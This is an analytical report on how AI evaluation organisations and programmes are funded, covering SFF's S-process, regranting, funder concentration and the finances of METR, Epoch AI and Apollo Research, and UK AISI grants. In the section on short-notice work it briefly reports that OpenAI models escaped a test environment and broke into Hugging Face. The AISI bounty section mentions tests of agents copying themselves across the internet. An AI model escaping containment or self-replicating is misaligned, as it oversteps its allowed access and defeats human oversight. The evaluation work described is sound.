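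The fund then uses what it calls the S-process. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. The curve never rises, because an organisation presumably spends its first money on its best ideas. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. The software allocates the budget in small slices. Each slice goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves. The software updates the values and repeats this until the money runs out.

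Suppose three recommenders are considering a biology benchmark and a hacking benchmark. All the values fall in a straight line.

| Recommender | Biology: value of first dollar | Biology: value reaches zero at | Hacking: value of first dollar | Hacking: value reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | $80,000 | 6 | $60,000 |
| Ben | 0 | $0 | 9 | $90,000 |
| Cleo | 0 | $0 | 9 | $90,000 |

The budget is $60,000 and the funder trusts all three recommenders equally, so they take turns giving $10,000 at a time. Ana starts with the biology benchmark, which she values at 8, compared with 6 for hacking. Ben and Cleo both choose hacking, which now has $20,000. On Ana's second turn, biology is worth 7 to her and hacking 4, so she chooses biology again. Ben and Cleo give to hacking once more. Biology ends up with $20,000 and hacking with $40,000, although two of the three recommenders considered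 the biology project worthless.

Averaging the three opinions would instead have given hacking the whole budget. Its average value would start at 8 and still be 3 after it received $50,000, which is above biology's starting average of about 2.7.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this difference. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This helps applicants with unusual ideas and no reputation, who can find one enthusiast more easily than they can win over a majority. The fund also adds a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves, but in 2025 that recommender directed only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total.

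The curves also lead to larger grants for applicants who seem able to use more money. For example, two applicants might do work of the same quality, with the first dollar to each worth 10, in a round where the money runs out when the value of another dollar has fallen to 5. If the recommender thinks that one could use up to $200,000 and the other up to $400,000, the first gets $100,000 and the second gets $200,000. Experienced applicants are more likely to know this and to have a believable plan for spending the larger sum.

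In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka announced a platform in 2026 that runs a faster version of the same process for any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. The first round has about $20 million, and further rounds are planned every three months. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money they recommend. This may attract people who would not do the work for free, but an evaluator who thinks most applicants are weak seems to lose income by recommending less money.

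### Regranting and small funds

In regranting, a donor gives another person, the regrantor, a budget and lets them choose the grants. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, is the best-known platform for this in AI safety. A regrantor can support a promising project without asking a committee, and a decision can take only days. Manifund publishes the grants.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of funders, reports that Manifund had one full-time employee and made 234 grants totalling about $6 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving had about 70 people working on AI safety and listed 226 public grants in that field. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving.

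A regrantor often knows things about an applicant that an application form wouldn't show, such as how well the person worked on a previous team. But regrantors are most likely to hear about projects from friends and colleagues, and they can make grants without anyone else's agreement. Publishing the grants lets outsiders notice favouritism, but only after the money has been paid out.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, used a small group of fund managers and advisers, many of them part-time. One person led the investigation of each application. The fund supported individuals and new projects, usually with $5,000 to $200,000, and often backed a person instead of an organisation. For example, it paid $40,680 towards nine months of tuition for a Stanford master's student working on technical AI governance, partly because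 of the student's perfect undergraduate grades and six graduate-level courses.

In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the fund's team published fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, including one for a six-month stipend for independent safety research. Applicants can learn more about the fund's standard from these cases than from a list of successful grants, which leaves out the applications that were narrowly rejected.

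The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in 2026 that it was closing, after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and expects most grants to be below $150,000 (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). The team wants to answer applicants quickly but won't promise a response time until it knows it can meet it. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of LTFF's average size.

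| Method | Who decides | Time | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme officer (Coefficient Giving) | An investigator, with approval from senior staff | About three to seven months | $1.8 million in 2025 |
| Combined preferences (SFF) | Twelve recommenders in 2025, and Tallinn | Six to eight months; early payments within about a month of approval | About $390,000 in 2025 |
| Regranting (Manifund) | One regrantor | Sometimes days | About $26,000 in 2025 |
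| Small fund (LTFF, now closing) | A few managers and advisers | Variable | About $43,000 since 2017 |

### What funders look for, and what can replace a track record

Coefficient Giving published its fullest list of criteria in the AI governance call. It considered six things:

- **Theory of change:** a plausible account of how the project would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe.
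- **Track record:** similar projects that the applicant has managed well, or other signs of promise.
- **Strategic judgement:** good decisions under uncertainty, clear reasoning and a sense of which problems are large.
- **Risks:** awareness of the most important ways in which the project could fail or do harm.
- **Cost-effectiveness:** a reasonable budget, including the time the project would take from other people.
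- **Scale:** a suitable size for a first grant.

The funder's staff concentrated on the first three criteria when they read an expression of interest. An applicant with no record could therefore do well on two of the three, but a skilled writer can also make a weak plan look strategic. The funder asked applicants to name only the serious risks, which is harder to fake because it requires knowing the subject.

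For research projects, Coefficient Giving was open to applicants without a record of good research if their proposal was especially promising and had a well-defined scope. It recommended naming advisers with relevant expertise and generally preferred applicants who worked with a think tank, university laboratory or similar institution, which can help with planning and publication. General support was much harder for newcomers to get, because Coefficient Giving expected organisations to propose work similar to what they had already done successfully.

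A pilot gives the funder better evidence than a reference does. Someone who wants to build a benchmark of 50 difficult tasks can first build three, run a current model on them and show that the scores make sense. Small funds matter most at this stage, because even a pilot costs money. The Transformative AI Fund's team argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot takes place. If the pilot succeeds, the applicant can use the results to support an application to Coefficient Giving for a larger sum.

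Coefficient Giving also treats its first grants as trials. It usually starts with one or two years of funding and considers a renewal, possibly a larger one, after seeing the results. If a project does well early, it may add money before the first grant ends. The first decision matters less under this approach because the funder can correct a mistake after a year or two. But a benchmark in this field can become obsolete in 14 months, before a two-year trial ends.

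SFF cannot recommend money to an independent researcher who lacks a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that receives and administers the funds. In 2025 one such sponsor, Ashgro, was to receive money for several small research groups. Having a sponsor solves a legal problem but is weak evidence that the research is good.

### How far can anyone trust these judgements?

The best evidence comes from medicine. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, collecting ratings and written comments from 43 reviewers on 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality, and an application's result depended more on the reviewer than on its content. Two ratings of the same application were on average no more similar than two ratings of different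 applications.

All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals and might have agreed more about bad ones. But cancer research has far more experienced reviewers and better-established standards than AI evaluation, so there is little reason to expect AI funders' reviewers to agree more when they choose among the strongest applicants.

In SFF's 2025 round, recommenders in all three tracks could assess the same applications, but they sometimes recommended very different amounts. Main Track recommenders recommended $1,423,000 for the biosecurity project SecureDNA, and Freedom Track recommenders $77,000. For PIBBSS, a research and training group, the amounts were $12,000 and $1,002,000 respectively. These gaps exaggerate the disagreement, because the tracks had different priorities and recommenders had less reason to fund a project that someone else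 had already funded. SFF tells past applicants that different people will probably see their next application and may have a different opinion of it.

If reviewers' errors are large and mostly independent, averaging their scores should cancel out some of the error. SFF instead largely follows the most enthusiastic recommender, so it will tend to pick projects that somebody has overestimated. This is a serious weakness if most sound projects are about equally valuable.

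Funding a project that one expert loves and two dismiss may be a good policy if a few projects are worth far more than the rest, because such a project is more likely to be one of those few than one that all three find acceptable. The Transformative AI Fund's team expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and hopes that an occasional great success will make up for them. METR's early work might well have divided a review panel in 2022, when few people had heard of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. But this reasoning applies better to new organisations and methods than to benchmarks. A benchmark with badly written tasks is useless, however original the idea behind it, and a careful expert can often find such mistakes in advance.

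A proper test of the four methods would compare what rejected and successful applicants went on to produce. Nobody appears to have done this for AI evaluation. Coefficient Giving does not normally require written reports from its grantees, although its investigators commonly check in every six months. This saves grantees a lot of paperwork but leaves outsiders with little to study. The Transformative AI Fund plans to publish quarterly reports explaining what it funded and why.

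### Ties between funders and applicants

In a small field, the people who know an applicant best are often friends, former colleagues or relatives. Open Philanthropy, for example, disclosed in a footnote to its 2023 call for benchmark proposals that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, the founder of METR's former parent organisation.

Christiano, who was close to METR, and Beth Barnes, its founder, also commented on a draft of the call, and the published version pointed applicants to METR's tasks and format. Every grantee who adopted the format made METR's tools more useful. The recommendation was also reasonable, because few other groups had working tasks to show and AISI already used the format.

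Ties between funders and applicants are hard to avoid when so few people have the relevant experience. Strict conflict-of-interest rules can exclude the most experienced applicants, but loosening them makes awards look like favours.

Similar overlaps occurred in SFF's 2025 round. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received a recommendation of $1.6 million. In an earlier round, SFF had let recommenders with a conflict answer questions about an organisation but not fund it. The 2025 figures are consistent with such a rule, since only $46,000 of MIRI's total came from the Main Track and nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track. But recommenders also discuss applications together and adjust their curves as they go, and outsiders cannot tell how much a colleague's presence affects those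 discussions.

SFF named nine of its twelve recommenders, and the other three chose to stay anonymous. Anonymity lets them give an honest opinion about people they may work with later, but it also prevents the public from checking whether they had ties to the winners. SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a grant, and in 2025 at least one recommender did so for each of two recommendations.

Some organisations now both receive and give out funding. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, receives money from Coefficient Giving and began making its own grants in 2026. SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lightcone Commons. An applicant who criticises one of these groups may later need its approval, so applicants could become afraid of offending organisations well beyond the largest funder.

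### How much of the money comes from one funder?

The *AI safety funder bulletin* used public grant lists and funders' announcements to estimate how much each funder gave. Its figures cover all AI safety work, including evaluation.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
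| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others | $29 million | $50 million |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **72%** | **56%** |

The shares are approximate. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another, and two small funds have no estimate for 2026. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure also omits its unpublished grants, so its real share may have been higher. Its share seems to be falling quickly, even though the sum is more than doubling. One of the main reasons is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models evaluators test.

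Funding for evaluation alone varies from year to year. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* classified the entries in Open Philanthropy's grant database and found that about $19 million of the funder's $28 million in technical safety grants in 2024 (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of this came from the 2023 call. The classification relied largely on grant titles, so it contains some errors. SFF's 2025 recommendations for METR, Palisade Research and SecureBio came to $2.4 million, some of which will pay for work other than testing models. The Audacious Project's $38 million for METR and RAND was larger than either. One exceptional gift can therefore matter as much as the largest funder's regular programme, but an ordinary applicant cannot plan on receiving one.

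Coefficient Giving's own spending probably understates its influence. When it ran the governance call, more than 20 other philanthropists had asked its staff to tell them about promising grants, and Coefficient Giving expected these donors to give over $50 million in the field in 2024. They did not act on most of its recommendations. Still, applicants who let the staff share their proposals were substantially more likely to get funding, and a proposal the staff disliked would probably never reach those donors by this route.

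Separate funders also share donors. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and Tallinn both helped fund the first round of Lightcone Commons. A researcher rejected by Coefficient Giving can apply to Lightcone Commons, where different people evaluate applications, but if Moskovitz loses interest in AI evaluation, both funders may have less money to give.

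Funders have tried to reduce this dependence. Of the $548,000 that SFF recommended for METR in 2025, $428,000 was a matching pledge, which SFF would pay only if METR raised the same amount from others by the end of September 2026. SFF hopes such pledges will bring in new donors and make its grantees more independent, but the pledges favour organisations that can already raise money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes a public database of funding opportunities intended instead for small projects and independent researchers. The database's creators argue that established funders are best suited to large grants, repeat grantees and people already in their networks.

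### Does this limit what evaluators measure?

Coefficient Giving's rules steer researchers towards catastrophic risk. Its 2025 call required every new benchmark to address such risk, but for work on the science of evaluation, the funder would consider any capability if the findings might carry over to dangerous ones. The governance call, the main alternative after April 2025, excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk.

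SFF offers somewhat more variety. It created its Fairness Track for projects that use AI to "empower the disempowered", and planned to spend $2 million to $4 million through it in 2025. The track's three recommenders directed only $1.8 million, about 5% of the round, while the other two tracks went over their budgets. That $1.8 million included $170,000 for a Cornell University laboratory that studies responsible AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's overall share of the money at 86%.

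The narrowing probably does little harm to tests of commercially useful skills, such as programming, because AI companies and their customers want those tests anyway. Harms that are neither catastrophic nor commercially interesting are more likely to go unmeasured. For example, a benchmark of whether AI systems give poor patients worse medical advice would not have been eligible for either of Coefficient Giving's calls. Government science agencies and other foundations may pay for such work, so it is impossible to tell from AI safety funders' grant lists alone how much of it is missing.

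Coefficient Giving defended its focus partly on the grounds that funding was scarce. In 2024 it estimated that philanthropists concerned about AI catastrophe gave less than $200 million a year, compared with about $10 billion for climate change in 2022. A funder with limited money has good reason to specialise in a neglected problem. But the estimates for 2026 add up to almost $1.8 billion, so lack of money is a weaker reason for leaving out other harms.

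Some critics think that evaluation gets too much funding. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* objects that Open Philanthropy's other technical safety grants fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024. It warns that evaluations may detect dangerous systems well without stopping anyone from building them or making anyone respond. This objection is reasonable where no company or government has promised to act on the results. The drop in funding was temporary, however, since Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reported $351 million in commitments for technical safety, security and training the following year.

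A funder concerned with catastrophe may still support applicants who don't share its expectations. Coefficient Giving told governance applicants that it expected many strong ones to disagree significantly with its staff. Under the 2023 call, Open Philanthropy recommended $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research skills led by Arvind Narayanan, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Narayanan is a computer scientist well known for his scepticism about claims of rapid AI progress. If AI systems do well on a test that a sceptic designed, other sceptics will find the result harder to dismiss.

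## How do evaluation organisations pay for staff and work beyond a single project?

Evaluation nonprofits pay for permanent staff mainly with general support, and some add income from contracts or products. Coefficient Giving has supplied about 96% of the value of Epoch AI's disclosed gifts. METR has many donors, who committed about $71 million over six months in 2026. Other evaluators have raised money from investors, who put $230 million into three companies that year.

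### What a project grant leaves unpaid

The pay needed to compete with AI companies for staff has risen quickly. METR's highest salary in 2024 was $243,560, according to the tax return summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Business Standard reported that by September 2026 METR was advertising jobs at up to $503,000. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, has offered $250,000 to $500,000 for researchers who know about mental health or child safety, without requiring them to be specialist engineers.

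*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new think tank that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including costs other than salary. At that rate, the largest grant from AISI's Challenge Fund, £200,000, would cover one person for little more than half a year. Few people will leave a secure job at an AI company for a position that short. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 after several funders committed over $30 million in 2025. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it listed competitive, long-term positions among the benefits of varied funding.

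Some necessary work isn't part of any single project. METR maintains Hawk, a platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and has released it for others to use. At least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR also has to protect the confidential material that AI companies share with it. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A funder that pays for a benchmark has little reason to pay for a security team, but METR could lose its access to unreleased models without one.

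Models also need retesting, and a grant for the first assessment does not pay for the second. METR's *Updates* list eight reviews or tests of particular models, risk reports and monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic between March and early November 2026. In May METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automated AI research, and in November it reviewed the same section of the August report. METR also assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, and thinks repeating such an assessment periodically is more promising than examining one model at each release.

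Evaluation organisations also take on work at short notice. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain what had happened, and METR took no payment, according to CNBC. On 13 November Transluce announced a six-week assessment inside OpenAI that would start in early December. OpenAI agreed to cover computing costs, but Transluce is paying its own staff, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The assessment was due to start about three weeks after the announcement, while applicants to Coefficient Giving typically wait three to seven months for money. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could hardly describe it in a proposal with milestones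 and a fixed budget.

General support solves these problems if it arrives early enough. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. But few funders can support a large organisation for long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that many of that year's good applicants were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them. An evaluator that succeeds with small grants may therefore have to find a different kind of donor.

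### Epoch AI: one donor for almost everything

Epoch AI found such a donor early. Its *Funders* lists every gift of $70,000 or more, and the gifts up to November 2026 add up as follows.

| Donor | Total disclosed, June 2022 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
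| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** |

The total excludes smaller gifts and a grant of undisclosed size from Schmidt Sciences for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. It also excludes contracts with companies and governments, which Epoch AI lists without prices. Coefficient Giving's share of all Epoch AI's income is therefore somewhat below 96%. If the missing items came to $10 million, the share would be about 80%. Epoch AI says most of its money comes from grants and donations.

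One payment from Coefficient Giving, of $22.7 million in October 2026, makes up 45% of the total, but the dependence on this funder began much earlier. Without that payment, Coefficient Giving's share would still be 92%. The payment is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient Giving has promised over three years, so it is probably the first annual instalment. If the other two arrive and nobody else gives more, the share will rise to about 98%.

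About $44 million of Coefficient Giving's money was general support, and the rest was for computing, improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark and a public tracker of data centres. This arrangement lets Epoch AI hire for several years ahead and study whatever it considers important. Its managers also spend less time on fundraising than they would with fifty donors.

Epoch AI has no other funding of similar size to fall back on. The other donors in the table have given $2.2 million in total, about a tenth of the October payment, and more than half of that came from Tallinn, either directly or through SFF. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding it, Epoch AI would have to dismiss most of its staff or quickly find many more paying clients, who would have more influence over what it studied.

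Coefficient Giving's priorities have changed before, so it could stop funding Epoch AI for reasons unrelated to Epoch AI's findings. A three-year funding promise at least gives Epoch AI time to prepare.

Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible as long as AI keeps growing, but if the industry slumped, Epoch AI's savings could shrink just as clients cut their research budgets.

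### METR: many donors and a few very large gifts

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, its first full year as a separate organisation. Contributions made up 99.7% of this, and the rest was investment income. METR spent $8.2 million, about half of it on salaries, and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for nearly eight months at that rate of spending.

METR's largest known source of money at that time was the Audacious Project, a pooled fund run by TED, the nonprofit known for its talks. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. In October 2024 the fund backed a project called Canary, in which METR would study what AI systems can do on their own and RAND would study how people could misuse them. METR expected to receive about $17 million of the project's roughly $38 million.

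The $17 million overlaps with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR recorded for 2024, so adding them would count some money twice. METR must have recorded at least $3.4 million of the $17 million in another year. The $17 million is about twice what METR spent in 2024.

A pooled fund lets donors support a field they don't know well, because they share the work of choosing grantees. It can also give a small organisation a sum that few donors would risk alone. Canary was formally a project, but its scope was so broad that its funding resembled general support. RAND (2024) described the project's plans to develop new methods, test each new generation of leading models before release, and share the tools with newer evaluators.

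However, donors who give through one pool can also stop giving together. The Audacious Project chooses a new group of grantees each year, and METR was one of ten recipients or partnerships in 2024, alongside school meal and coral reef projects. METR could not assume that the fund would choose it again, so it had to find other donors before the money ran out.

In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, more than five times its contributions in all of 2024. The money will pay for risk assessments, incident investigations, tests of monitoring systems, and studies of what AI agents can do alone and of AI systems that improve themselves. These commitments are promises, and donors may pay them over several years or attach conditions.

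The supporters METR lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. AISI has also contributed, and a small part of METR's income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. METR does not list Coefficient Giving as a donor.

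METR's funding is probably much safer than Epoch AI's, but METR names its donors without publishing the amounts they give, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on the largest one. Having twenty donors offers little protection if one gives 80% of the money. Epoch AI's dependence is easy to criticise partly because Epoch AI discloses it so fully.

METR's growth also creates a new risk. If it employed 50 people at $700,000 each per year, including computing and all other costs, it would spend $35 million a year. The $71 million would last about two years, after which METR would need more than two and a half times what donors gave in 2024, every year. Business Standard put its staff at around 35 in September 2026, and as long as METR cannot hire fast enough, the unspent money works as a reserve. The risk will increase if hiring becomes easier, because salaries are hard to cut when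 a donor leaves.

### Transluce and AVERI: smaller nonprofits with mixed support

A young organisation's savings can look large only because it has not finished hiring. Transluce launched in October 2024. According to Siviq, a database of nonprofits' finances, it took in $6.9 million that year and spent $1.7 million. The remaining $5.2 million would have covered three more years at that rate. But around the end of 2025 Transluce was trying to raise $11 million in a single year. If it spent that much a year, the same reserve would last less than six months.

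In its appeal on the donation platform Manifund, Transluce planned to spend 60% of the money on expanding its existing research and 15% on evaluating new models and urgent public risks. Much of the research produces tools for other evaluators, such as Docent, which analyses long records of what AI agents did. More than 25 organisations have used Docent, including METR, Apollo Research and Anthropic. Funding Docent therefore helps many evaluators, but produces fewer finished assessments from Transluce itself.

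Transluce said that about 20% of its funding was earned income, which it wanted to build into a sustainable business. Donations would give it time to do so, and would later subsidise public work that no customer wants to buy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that no AI developer paid the organisation in 2025, so its earned income presumably came from other customers, such as the European AI Office, which employs it as a contractor.

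Employees of Anthropic provided 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 and employees of OpenAI provided 6%, all as unrestricted gifts. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, so it gives up a group of donors who supplied more than a third of Transluce's revenue. Apart from any conflict of interest, these gifts make Transluce's funding depend partly on how two companies perform, because many of their employees probably hold much of their wealth in company shares and would have less to give if the shares fell.

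When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. The money raised was enough to pay for its planned staff of 14 for about 14 months. Its founder, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, named six colleagues at the time and said more donations would let him hire more. AVERI can grow gradually because it mainly studies how audits should work and does not intend to become a large auditor, so it has less need than METR for a team that can start an assessment at short notice.

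Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money. Its supporters include Coefficient Giving, the nonprofit Fathom, current and former AI company employees below executive level, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees audits as a way to check whether companies comply with the standards it is writing. Such donors are valuable because they have a lasting business reason to care about evaluation, but they may prefer audits that serve an insurer's needs over those that matter most to the public.

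### Apollo Research: from charity to company

Apollo Research started as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, with a start-up grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It argued that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that it could not meet it at scale as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026).

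Apollo Research raised seed capital, the first outside investment in a young company, in a round led by the venture firm 50Y. A separate team will develop products, starting with software that monitors AI agents as they write code. Apollo will continue to evaluate models for AI companies, and expects philanthropists to keep funding part of its governance work and research. This suggests that, even with investors, it does not expect customers to pay for all the work it considers important.

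The change raised the question of who owned the results of research that donors had paid for. Apollo Research hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo said it had told foundations in advance that it might make such a change, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023. Its announcement did not give the price, so outsiders cannot judge whether the nonprofit got a good deal. Foundations that fund other evaluators could avoid such doubts by settling the terms of ownership and sale when they make the first grant.

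To protect its mission, Apollo Research reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid AI progress. If the board grows to six, a second seat will go to such a director. Because these directors will hold a third of the seats at either size, they can object to a decision but could not block it in an ordinary vote if all the others supported it. Apollo Research said it was still working on further safeguards.

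### Evaluators built for investors

Other evaluators started as businesses. Vals AI tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. In August 2026 it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan (2026) wrote in *Series A* that revenue had already reached eight times the total for 2025. CNBC reported that the staff had grown from eight to about 30 that year.

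The growth of Vals AI is good evidence that tests of ordinary professional work, which Coefficient Giving's 2025 call largely excluded, can be funded without philanthropy. Businesses use its results to decide which model to buy, and AI companies cite them when they release new models. Vals AI has also begun to measure more dangerous abilities, with a new benchmark for computer security and an index of AI systems' ability to improve themselves. It developed the index with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Nobody yet knows whether customers will pay for this work year after year, or whether Vals AI will have to fund it with profits from its other tests.

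Larger sums have gone to LMArena, which ranks models by the preferences of millions of users. LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and by December 2025, less than four months after it launched this service, its annualised sales had passed $30 million. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models, raised $40 million. AI companies name it as an evaluator in 11 recent system cards, the reports they publish about new models, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*.

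An evaluator funded by investors can hire before it has customers and, unlike a nonprofit, can offer employees shares. It also doesn't have to persuade a foundation that its work prevents a catastrophe. But investors expect the company to become much more valuable. LMArena's valuation was more than 50 times its annual rate of sales, a price that makes sense only if sales grow enormously. That pressure gives a company good reason to drop an important test if few people buy it. Investors may also eventually sell the company, possibly to a firm whose models it evaluates.

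A commercial evaluator can lose its main customer, just as a nonprofit can lose its main donor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that small assessors may come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an evaluator that sells mainly to them cannot easily replace one that leaves. LMArena's clients include OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Gray Swan plans to use part of its new funding to strengthen its relationships with leading AI companies. Vals AI has a better chance of avoiding this dependence because far more businesses use AI models than build them.

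## What evaluation work does the British government pay for?

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has paid for outside evaluation work through a bounty, grants and contracts. The bounty ran in 2024 and 2025 and paid for test tasks. Most of the money from AISI's three grant programmes went to research other than capability testing. The bounty and all three grant programmes had closed by December 2026. AISI gets most of its outside evaluation work through contracts. Eight contracts for evaluations and closely related services since 2023 total almost £15 million, about three times the budget of AISI's Challenge Fund.

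### The bounty for test tasks

In late 2024 AISI wanted more tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as whether an agent could copy itself across the internet, which might weaken human control over it. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds, software that gives a model tools and instructions and helps it recover from errors.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) first asked applicants for only a task design, which a member of its technical staff reviewed. If the design was good enough, the applicant received £2,000 for computing, agreed a deadline with AISI and got feedback while building the task. AISI made the main payment only after the applicant submitted a finished task that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or about £3,000–15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional work. So many people were interested that AISI extended the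 deadline for designs by two weeks, to 14 December. Finished tasks were due by 15 March 2025.

Reviewing designs first removes much of contributors' usual risk in a bounty, because they find out early whether AISI wants the task. But they can still lose weeks of work. If a programmer builds three tasks at 60 hours each and AISI accepts two at £150 an hour, the programmer earns £18,000 for 180 hours, or £100 an hour. That is good pay for evenings and weekends, but too unpredictable to rely on for a year's income. The bounty best suited people with another job, or evaluators who already had a half-built task.

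A bounty also costs the buyer money to run. In October 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent ministry, hired a small company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations. DSIT (2025) put the contract at £2.3 million and said the fund was meant to "massively increase" the number of tests AISI could run. DSIT did not name the bounty, but the contract was very probably for it, since it ended two weeks after the bounty's last deadline. At AISI's advertised prices, the full £2.3 million would have paid for between about 150 and 770 tasks. The real number must be lower, since Smarter Society also had to cover its own costs.

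### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund had £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000 each, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Evaluators competed for these grants with researchers working on safeguards against misuse, human oversight of AI agents and the protection of hospitals, banks and energy grids. Applicants also had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, a condition that is harder to meet for an organisation with general support.

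An applicant started with an eligibility statement and an expression of interest. If AISI shortlisted the project, one of its researchers, called a research sponsor, helped the applicant write the full application. The sponsor knows which questions AISI's testing teams cannot answer, so the finished work is more likely to be useful to them. But a researcher who wants the money has good reason to accept the sponsor's view of what is worth measuring. A grant investigator at Coefficient Giving has similar influence over a proposal, but doesn't work for an organisation that itself tests AI models.

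The government published two different timetables. On its own website, the AI Security Institute promised a reply to the EOI in two to four weeks and a decision within four weeks of the full application, which would take about two weeks to write. Applicants could therefore expect an answer in about two and a half months at most. On the government's grants portal, the Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* page allowed 12 weeks for each of the two decisions, or almost six months before counting the time spent writing. Only the faster timetable compares well with the three to seven months that Coefficient Giving's process takes.

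### Payment in arrears

The two websites also gave different payment terms, which matters more to a small organisation. According to AISI's own site, grantees would be reimbursed monthly, after spending the money and reporting on their milestones. Under the portal's harsher standard terms, AISI would make a single payment at the end of the project, once it had approved a final report, though part payments were possible case by case.

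Suppose a new nonprofit wins £180,000 for a year's work and spends £15,000 a month. It reports on its first month, and AISI takes another month to check the report and pay. By then the nonprofit has spent £30,000 and received nothing. It will need between £15,000 and £30,000 of its own money throughout the project. If AISI pays only at the end, the nonprofit will need the full £180,000.

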